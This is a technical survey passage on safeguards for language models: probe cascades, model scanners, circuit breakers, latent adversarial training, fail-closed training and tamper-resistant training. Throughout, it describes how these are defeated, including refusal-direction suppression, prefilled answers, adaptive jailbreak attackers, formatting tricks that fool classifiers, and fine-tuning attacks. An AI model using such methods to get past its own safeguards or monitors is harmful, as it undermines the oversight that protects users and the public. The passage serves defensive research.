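Suppose a host receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A probe catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Someone who sends 50 harmless requests in a week would have about a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the probe would raise about 500 false alarms a day.

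Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. A *cascade* eases this tradeoff by sending the requests that the probe flags to a larger classifier instead of blocking them. If that classifier clears 99% of the harmless requests it receives and catches 95% of the harmful ones, the host wrongly blocks about 100 requests a day and stops about 86 of the 100 attacks. The host also runs the larger classifier on only 1% of traffic.

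This arithmetic assumes that the probe and the classifier make unrelated mistakes, but the two may well misclassify the same chemistry question. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, so combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

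In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation, and the final score is 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's. They compared this design with three others:

| System | Compute overhead, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
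|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The refusal figure in the last row comes from a trial on real traffic in December 2025, during which the probe escalated about 5.5% of requests. The refusal figure counts everything the system flagged, including any real attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

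The probe clearly reduced the computation the system needs, and it may also have made the system harder to break, but the evidence for that is weaker. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, attackers found one serious vulnerability, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, the expected number in that many attempts would be 1.7, so finding only one could be luck.

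### Long and unfamiliar inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team, from Google DeepMind, trained most of its probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, averaging over 900,000 tokens, in which a request accompanied large amounts of code. They also tested harmless conversations about security and attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories:

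| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Long attacks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 0.5% | 8.2% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 75.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 3.3% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 1.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
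| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 19.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt hides a short attack, as in the 1,000-token example. Taking the highest moving average finds the attack but also flags three-quarters of the harmless security conversations. An *attention probe* learns how much weight to give each token, and restricting it to windows of ten tokens mostly solved the problem with long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

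The windowed probe still flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, too many for a probe that blocks requests by itself. So Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade with two thresholds. It accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The weighted error counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Google has since drawn on this work to deploy probes in Gemini.

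The windowed probe from Kramár and colleagues, which reads only the prompt, missed twice as many story attacks as Flash did. They acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output, but its probes also read the answer, where a disguised request may become obvious.

A probe can also learn misleading correlations from its training data. In an early Anthropic experiment, described in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that academic formatting instructions were correlated with harmlessness in their synthetic examples. Adding such instructions to harmful prompts made the classifiers rate almost all of them harmless.

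### Probes in later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, describes a similar cascade against cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. On most interfaces, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answers flagged requests. In one test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build exploits for known browser flaws. Flagging took an average of 27 turns, so the model may have already done useful work by then.

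Within hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on single questions. About two days later they could sometimes get through several steps of a longer task, but not reliably through a whole one. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts produced two successful jailbreaks, each limited to one fairly simple task. The contest used Opus 4.8 with a probe trained on that model's activations, so it was not an exact test of Fable 5's safeguards.

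Anthropic accepted more false alarms in return for this protection. In July, it said it had given Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, which blocks some harmless security work. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early estimate that over 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model. In the other sessions, fewer than 5%, some filter triggered a switch, though not necessarily the one for cyberattacks. Sessions contain many requests, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, but it illustrates how much the rate depends on where a company sets the threshold. Claude Opus 5, released later, has the same cyber safeguards, except that Anthropic loosened them for some work on vulnerabilities in source code.

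### Detecting altered safety training

Activations can also help someone judge a whole model. For example, a company that downloads an open-weight model may want to know whether a previous owner removed its safety training. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) cites a study in which modified models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

AMS, the Activation-based Model Scanner, runs pairs of prompts through a model. The prompts in each pair differ only in whether they contain harmful content. AMS reads the activations a little over a third of the way through the network, finds a direction that separates the two groups, and measures the gap between their averages in standard deviations (σ). A gap of 4σ is four times the typical spread within a group. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds and generates no text. AMS can also compare a model's direction with that of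 a trusted copy.

*AMS* (2026), the April preprint, reported clearly separated scores: 3.8σ to 8.4σ for four intact chat models and 1.1σ to 1.3σ for three "uncensored" ones. A later version, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), is more cautious. It covers 14 model configurations and uses leave-one-out testing, which classifies each configuration using thresholds set on the other 13.

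AMS classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%), but with such a small sample, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The individual scores are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals typically 3.4σ wide.

Some alterations also leave the measured structure intact. DarkIdol, a model fine-tuned to be uncensored, complied with 97% of harmful requests, even though it scored 5.45σ and its direction had not moved. Presumably it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer acts on the difference. An altered Gemma 2 model scored 4.54σ, well within the range of intact models, and only a comparison with the original revealed the change.

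An accuracy of 71% is enough to decide which downloaded models to test first. A low score is a reason to test a model's behaviour thoroughly, but a high score does not show that the model is safe. Google suggests using AMS as an automatic gate before deployment, which would be risky without behavioural tests.

### What fine-tuning does to a probe

A probe is trained on one model's activations, which fine-tuning can change. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and retested them after 12 kinds of model update. Duan measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

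| Update | Large drops | Probes left with an AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights less precisely) | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Across all the updates, performance dropped sharply for 57% of the probes for private information, 36% of those for harmful requests and 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probes for harmful requests typically caught 10 percentage points fewer positives than before. Even that rate is too high for ordinary traffic, so a modest fall in AUC can hide a serious loss of detection.

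Fine-tuning mostly moved the information instead of erasing it. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The host runs the same prompts through the old and new models, learns a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the result. This repaired all 111 degraded cases in the repair test. A host that lets customers fine-tune could do this for each customer's copy, though Duan tested only routine updates, not training designed to fool a probe.

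Other researchers are looking for probes that need less repair. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that refusal training damaged standard probes much more than quantization did. Its "anchored" probes, which describe an activation by its similarity to reference examples, lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average in Qwen2.5-7B. Alpman (2026) found in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* that simple probes based on differences between averages transferred best between models.

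Some probes may need no repair after fine-tuning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes from four base models still worked, unchanged, on successors fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. But Duan found a sevenfold difference between subjects, so a host can't assume that its own probes will work as well, and should retest them after every fine-tuning run.

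## Training a model so that its internal representations resist harmful use

Probes and steering vectors protect a model only while someone runs them alongside it. A developer can instead train the model's weights so that its activations behave as intended without these tools. Further training can still damage this safeguard, and resisting that damage requires methods designed to do so.

### Circuit breakers

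Refusal training mostly teaches a model to start its answer with a refusal. If a jailbreak gets the model past that point, the model can usually write the rest of the harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore targeted the activations that occur as the model produces the harmful answer. They reasoned that these activations would be much the same whatever prompt led to the answer, so one safeguard could work against new attacks.

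The training uses two collections of text. One contains harmful answers. The other contains text the model should handle as before: ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound alarming and, for models that already refuse well, examples of refusals. A frozen copy of the original model reads each text alongside the model in training, and two losses compare their activations at chosen layers (10 and 20 in Llama 3 8B):

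$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert_2$$

The first loss applies to harmful text and pushes the new activation away from its original direction. Suppose the original activation is (3, 1). At the start of training the two models are identical, so the cosine similarity between their activations is 1, and so is the loss. If training moves the new activation to (1, −3), at right angles to the original, the loss falls to 0. The loss is cut off at zero, so pushing the activation further does not lower it.

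The second loss applies to ordinary text and holds its activations in place. If an activation drifts from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the loss is 1, and training pulls it back. Over $T$ training steps, the balance between the two losses shifts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

At step 0 only the rerouting loss counts, and by the last step both losses count equally. Neither loss specifies what the model should write in place of the harmful answer, so an interrupted answer can turn into nonsense. In one example, Zou and colleagues wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, as the opening of a drug recipe. The activations had already turned away from their original direction before the model generated any text.

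The original results were impressive. Each attack figure below is an average across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. MT-Bench rates conversation quality out of 10.

| Model | Attack success, before | With circuit breakers | MT-Bench, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 76.7% | 9.8% | 7.60 | 7.53 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
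| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.1% | 3.8% | 8.05 | 8.00 | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The main drawback was over-refusal, which nearly tripled in Llama 3. Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with probes set to refuse about as many harmless requests. On five of the tests, Llama 3's attack success rate averaged 3.1% with circuit breakers, 9.0% with a linear probe and 6.8% with a small neural-network probe. Changing the representations therefore worked better than reading them, although the probes did well without changing the model. None of the attackers in this comparison was trying to fool the probe.

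### What later tests of circuit breakers found

A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) contradicted the robustness claims, reporting a 100% attack success rate after a few simple changes to one of the original attacks. That attack alters the vectors that represent the input tokens. This requires access to the weights, so the result matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

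*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that hosted models are also at risk. It used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that only writes text and adapts to the safeguard it faces. This attacker also succeeded on every request in the HarmBench collection, and the team checked the successes by hand to make sure it had not simply fooled the grader. The result counts against the idea that harmful answers share a representation whatever the prompt. Presumably the attacker found prompts that led to harmful answers through activations that the training had not covered.

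Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, found that some protection remains, at least in one model. They retrained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B with circuit breaking and set an adaptive attacker on each. Several graders then assessed the same answers, including one instructed to count only answers that would be of practical use:

| Grader | Llama 3, unprotected | With circuit breaking | Qwen 3, unprotected | With circuit breaking |
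|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 98.5% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 97.1% |
| HarmBench | 83.9% | 38.1% | 72.2% | 65.4% |
| Practical use only | 66.3% | 12.7% | 60.0% | 44.4% |

Circuit breaking appears useless or very effective on Llama 3, depending on the grader. The last row is probably the most relevant to real harm, since a broken answer may look harmful without helping anyone do harm. But even by that measure, the method was much less effective on Qwen 3, so a developer can't assume that results on one model will hold for another.

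Simko and colleagues also tried to control how the safeguard fails. They collected "honeypot" answers, which sound harmful but contain useless instructions, and trained the models to avoid both honeypots and truly harmful answers, while preferring honeypots to harmful ones. With this addition, the share of attacks on Qwen 3 that produced something useful fell from 44.4% to 8.3%. On Llama 3, the share rose from 12.7% to 20.0%, possibly because the researchers had chosen the training settings using a different kind of attack.

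### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training trains a model to resist jailbreak prompts. *Latent adversarial training* (LAT) instead trains it to resist changes to its activations that would cause harmful output. Finding effective prompts is slow because text changes one token at a time and each change needs testing. Activations are continuous, so an algorithm can directly compute the changes that would cause the most harm.

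Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version. Let $f$ be the model's early layers and $g$ the rest. For each harmful request $x$, the training first looks for the disturbance $\delta$, no longer than a limit $\epsilon$, that makes a harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\ y_{\text{harmful}}\big)$$

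It then holds $\delta^*$ fixed and updates the weights $\theta$ so that the model refuses anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\ y_{\text{refusal}}\big)$$

The toy model refuses whenever the first of its two numbers exceeds 2. With $\epsilon = 1.5$, the worst disturbance moves a harmful request from (3, 1) to (1.5, 1), where the model complies. Training then changes the later layers until the model refuses there too. The harmless question about killing a computer process is close by, at (1.6, 1.6), so an update that is too broad would make the model refuse that as well. To limit this, Sheshadri and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the training or penalised changes in the model's answers to them.

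In practice they disturbed four evenly spaced layers, and only at the tokens of the prompt. For the results below they also disturbed the vectors that represent the input tokens:

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Prompts rewritten by another model | Optimised string appended | Answer begun for the model | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 3.9% | 13.5% | 63.9% |
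| Refusal training with disturbances | 3.3% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. They may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the answers their grader counted as successful attacks were false positives. The disturbances lowered the score on the knowledge test by about two and a half points. Training took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while R2D2, an older method that searches for attack strings during training, took over 6,000 times as much.

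LAT can also remove behaviour that a developer doesn't know how to trigger. A *backdoor* is a hidden phrase that makes a model misbehave. A developer who doesn't know the phrase has no obvious behaviour to train against, but disturbing the model's activations can produce similar behaviour without it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models with backdoors. Preference training alone mostly failed to remove the backdoors, but combining it with LAT worked in all five models. In one model, answers given after the hidden phrase scored −8.7 with preference training alone and 2.7 with LAT added, where higher scores mean safer answers. Neither method had used the phrase in training.

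### Whether refusal becomes more concentrated

An experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat suggests that training a model to refuse under many disturbances can concentrate refusal in fewer components. Researchers applied an untargeted form of LAT at one early layer, then broke down the differences between the activations for harmful and harmless requests into components. The largest component accounted for 44% of the variation in the original model and more than half after LAT. After LAT, the top two components together accounted for about 75%.

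A more concentrated representation is easier to capture with a single refusal direction, so it could also be easier to suppress. When the researchers suppressed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model refused 17% of harmful requests and the original refused 20%. With 520 requests, that gap could be due to chance. When they suppressed the same direction in both models, the LAT model refused more often than the original.

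*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports a similar test on models trained with targeted LAT. With the refusal direction suppressed, harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time in Gemma 2 9B and 7% in Llama 2 7B, but 52% in Llama 3 8B and 57% in Gemma 2 2B. Before LAT, the four rates ranged from 60% to 92%. LAT helps, but it seems to leave some models heavily dependent on one direction.

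### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

A developer who worries about that dependence can remove the refusal direction during training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, with good reason, because jailbreaks tend to weaken the same direction. Arditi and colleagues had shown this for one jailbreak string in one small model, and Yu and colleagues found it with four kinds of jailbreak in three larger models. When they restored the direction to its usual strength on harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working.

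ReFAT is refusal training with one change. It removes the refusal direction from the activations at every layer on a random share of the harmful examples, so the model must learn to refuse without it. Because training keeps altering the activations, ReFAT recalculates the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Removing this direction replaces LAT's search for the worst disturbance, so a training step takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for LAT.

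Attack success rates fell in all three models:

| Model | Optimised string appended | Prompts rewritten by another model | Refusal direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.1% to 13.3% | 29.9% to 11.5% | 53.3% to 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.5% to 16.6% | 69.7% to 21.8% | 85.6% to 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 61.4% to 11.6% | 38.4% to 8.8% | 92.8% to 18.8% |

Scores on a knowledge test fell by less than a point or rose slightly. Over-refusal barely changed in two of the models and rose by four points in Mistral. The over-refusal test was a little easy, because the training data included 150 alarming but harmless questions from the same collection as the test questions.

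On Llama 3, LAT did better than ReFAT against appended strings (9.1%) and worse against rewritten prompts (20.7%). ReFAT's clearest advantage was when the refusal direction was suppressed, where LAT still let 45% of harmful requests through. ReFAT trains on that same disturbance, so this advantage is weaker evidence about attacks in general. Some of the strings that still worked on ReFAT made the model respond in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their own comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results.

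### Building several routes to refusal

Engineers call a system *fail-closed* if it denies access when part of it breaks, like a door that stays locked in a power cut. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, since suppressing one direction is often enough to make a model comply. ReFAT trains a model to refuse even when its current refusal direction is removed, but it never removes several directions at once, so refusal might come to depend on a different single direction. In February 2026, Coalson and Hong proposed removing every refusal direction found so far and training the model to refuse in another way.

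Their training runs for up to ten rounds. Each round searches for a new direction $r_k$ that controls refusal in the current model and adds it to the list. The model then trains on harmful requests $x$ with refusals $y$, and on harmless requests $u$, to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{new}}\big(y \mid x;\ r_1, \dots, r_k \text{ removed}\big) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid u)\big)$$

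The first term rewards the model for refusing when all the listed directions are removed. The second, computed with nothing removed, keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. In a stream of three numbers, the first round might remove the first number, so the model has to base refusal on the other two. If it uses the second, the next round removes that too, leaving only the third. SafeNeuron applies the same idea to neurons.

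Coalson and Hong tested the result with six kinds of jailbreak. Each cell gives the average attack success rate, then the share of 50 alarming but harmless questions that the model refused:

| Model | Original | LAT | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2%, 28% | 1.3%, 90% | 1.0%, 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9%, 2% | 2.0%, 40% | 0.5%, 8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9%, 2% | 3.3%, 24% | 1.1%, 12% |
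| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5%, 0% | 3.2%, 26% | 4.6%, 24% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5%, 6% | 0.6%, 14% | 1.1%, 4% |

The two methods stop jailbreaks about equally well, with no statistically significant difference between their averages. Fail-closed training leads to fewer refusals of harmless questions than LAT in every model. Part of that advantage may come from its training data, which included 200 questions from the same collection, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' recipe for LAT uses general conversations. Their own test found only 0.2% over-refusal in Llama 3, compared with 40% here, so the measured rate also depends heavily on the choice of harmless questions.

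The newer Granite 4.1 8B gave a similar result. Fail-closed training cut its attack success rate from 46.0% to 1.9%, and the model answered all 50 harmless questions.

### Whether the routes are independent

Coalson and Hong tested whether Llama 3 8B had learned several independent routes to refusal, which a low attack success rate alone does not prove. Suppressing all ten directions found during training raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. For comparison, they trained another version with only the latest direction removed in each round. It also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but suppressing them all raised the rate to 97%. Removing the old directions together evidently makes the model learn a substitute.

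However, only the first five of the ten directions were noticeably active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong think the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that a single direction can't describe. The finished Llama 3 model also still has a partial weak point. A new search found a direction whose suppression let 17% of harmful requests through, compared with 93% in the original model.

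Coalson and Hong also tested whether fail-closed training makes refusal less dependent on a few weights. They used Wei and colleagues' set difference to select weights in four models, then set increasing numbers of them to zero. In three of the original models, the attack success rate reached 85% while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by less than 8%. After fail-closed training, the rate passed 85% only once accuracy had fallen by about 19%.

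Llama 3 8B was harder to break both before and after the training. Attacks on the original model reached a success rate of 88% after a 13% loss of accuracy, while attacks on the trained version reached only 78% after a loss of nearly 25%. So training with a goal defined only on activations also changed how the weights support refusal, and removing the safeguard now damages more of the model. The keyword grader used to measure attack success may have counted nonsense as compliance, so the trained models may be harder to break than these figures suggest.

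The safeguard also failed when someone wrote the first few words of a harmful answer for the model. The trained Llama 3 model continued the answer more than 80% of the time. Training on harmful requests teaches a model to refuse at the start of its answer, whereas circuit breakers act on the harmful answer itself. In Zou and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers cut the success rate of this attack on Llama 3 from 84.9% to 3.3%. Coalson and Hong did not test models trained to reason before they answer, whose refusals may work differently.

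### Preventative steering

ReFAT and fail-closed training take away a direction the developer wants, so the weights have to learn a replacement. *Preventative steering* removes the need for the weights to learn an unwanted direction by supplying that direction during training.

The idea comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), in which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make up facts. A *persona vector* is a direction for one such trait, calculated as another difference in means, this time between a model's activations under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it. Fine-tuning on flawed data often moved a model along these directions, even when the data was not designed to teach the trait.

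An operator could let this happen and subtract the vector afterwards, every time the model runs. Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning instead, and removes it when training ends. Suppose the training examples are easiest to imitate when the activation along a flattery vector is 3, and the model starts at $a = 1$. With steering of strength $s$, a simple loss and its slope would be

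$$\mathcal{L} = (a + s - 3)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = 2(a + s - 3)$$

Without steering, the slope is −4, and training changes the weights until $a$ reaches 3. With $s = 2$, the slope is 0 from the start, so this part of the loss does not change the weights. After training, the developer removes the steering, which leaves $a$ at 1.

In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, preventative steering limited the growth of unwanted traits and preserved general knowledge better than subtracting the vector after fine-tuning. However, a single direction may not fully capture a real trait, and the developer has to know which traits to guard against. Like repairs made after fine-tuning, the method suits a service where the developer runs the fine-tuning, but not a model that users download and fine-tune themselves.

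## Safeguards meant to survive retraining, and removing knowledge altogether

Many researchers argue that an attacker who can change a model's weights and knows where a safeguard is can undo it. The experiments that disabled selected weights or attention heads in Llama 2 support this view, because the model stopped refusing but kept most of its other abilities, presumably including whatever it knew about weapons or hacking. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a removable "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities.

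If that is right, a lasting safeguard has to extend through so much of the network that removing it takes nearly as much work as retraining the model. The alternative is a model that doesn't have the dangerous knowledge at all.

### Removing what an attacker would build on

A refusing model is easy to retrain to comply because it still processes harmful text competently. Suppose the toy two-number stream is at (3, 1) partway through a recipe for poison and at (1, 3) partway through a threatening letter. The later layers can distinguish the two texts and predict a suitable next word for each, so the attacker only has to stop the refusals. If the activations for both texts were random draws from the same cloud of points, the later layers couldn't distinguish them, and the attacker would have to teach the model much more than to stop refusing.

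Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, try to bring this about with a method called RepNoise. It minimises a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first part is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. The second measures, at each layer, how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise. The third is the prediction loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training makes those answers less likely.

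Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on harmful answers at six strengths. A classifier rated the resulting models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 1:

| Version of the model | Before the attack | After the weakest attack | After the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
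| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Extra refusal training gave no protection. RepNoise without its noise term gave none against the strongest attack. That version had mostly changed the last layers and left the earlier ones able to process harmful text. The full RepNoise method lowered the model's scores on seven general tests by at most two points each, and the model could still learn harmless tasks.

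To test whether the safeguard had to be deep, Rosati and colleagues repeated the training with some layers frozen. RepNoise gave no protection when the earliest layers were frozen, but worked about as well as before when the last twelve were frozen. However, harmfulness after one attack rose to 0.67 when only the very last layer was frozen, compared with 0.13 when the last twelve were. This suggests that the outcome can vary a lot between training runs.

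RepNoise also made it harder for a linear probe to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones, so a developer who wants to use both RepNoise and a probe should check that the probe still works.

Rosati and colleagues report that stronger attacks can still defeat this protection, and so can harmful examples from a dataset the defender didn't use. The second weakness is serious because an attacker is unlikely to use the same data as the defender.

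### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, rehearse the attack during training. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and runs two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to undo the safeguard. In the outer loop, the defender measures how far the attacker got and adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less. For dangerous knowledge, the outer loop runs 750 times with a variety of attackers. The defender minimises

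$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the original weights and attack($\theta$) for the weights after the simulated attack. The first term is the attackers' average success, and the second penalises damage to the model's other abilities.

Calculating how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 training steps would take a great deal of computation, so the defender treats the attacker's changes as a fixed shift. Suppose a weight is 2, the attack moves it to 5, and the slope of the defender's loss at 5 is 4. The defender updates the original weight as if the slope at 2 were also 4. With a step size of 0.1, this lowers the weight by 0.4, to 1.6, and the next attack starts from there.

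How the defender measures the attacker's success matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to make the attacker's prediction loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding high *entropy*, which is greatest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, worked better and eventually held the attacker back at every step.

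The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The scores below come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing yields 25%. RMU is an unlearning method with no special resistance to tampering. Paired figures show the score before the attacks, then the average after them. The last column gives scores on a general knowledge test.

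| Subject | No safeguard | RMU | TAR | Other knowledge, no safeguard | Other knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The attacks undid most of RMU's effect but little of TAR's. However, TAR lowered the model's scores on other knowledge by an average of 10.6 points. In the biology experiment, the model lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing on subjects it was meant to keep.

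TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the protected model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model, and its conversation score was 6.3 out of 10 instead of 8.1. A model with circuit breakers complied with 84.8%, so changing a model's representations doesn't by itself make it resist retraining. Refusal is probably harder to protect than the removal of knowledge because the attacker only needs to change the model's behavior, without teaching it anything new.

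### How the test settings affect the result

An attacker can try again after a failure, so a safeguard's worst result matters more than its average. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied when attackers used methods like LoRA or training settings outside the range TAR had trained against.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined RepNoise and TAR and found that how durable they appeared depended heavily on details of the test. Just reordering the training examples used in an attack could change the result. The researchers warn that evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are, and advise others to claim resistance only to the specific kinds of attack they have tested thoroughly.

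Researchers have since built shared tests so that developers don't have to design their own. *TamperBench* (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including versions with added defences, and found that current defences of this kind mostly fail. It also found signs that later training affects how well a model resists tampering, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3, so a result on one family may not carry over to the other. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but *TamperBench* cites an assessment that the best withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure for unlearning methods designed to resist tampering.

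Most developers of leading open-weight models don't report such tests, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI is an exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the company fine-tuned its gpt-oss models adversarially and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This tests how dangerous the altered model can become, which may matter more than how long its refusals last.

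### Unlearning by misdirecting activations

*Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. If it worked, an attacker who stopped the model from refusing would gain little, because the dangerous knowledge would no longer be in the model.

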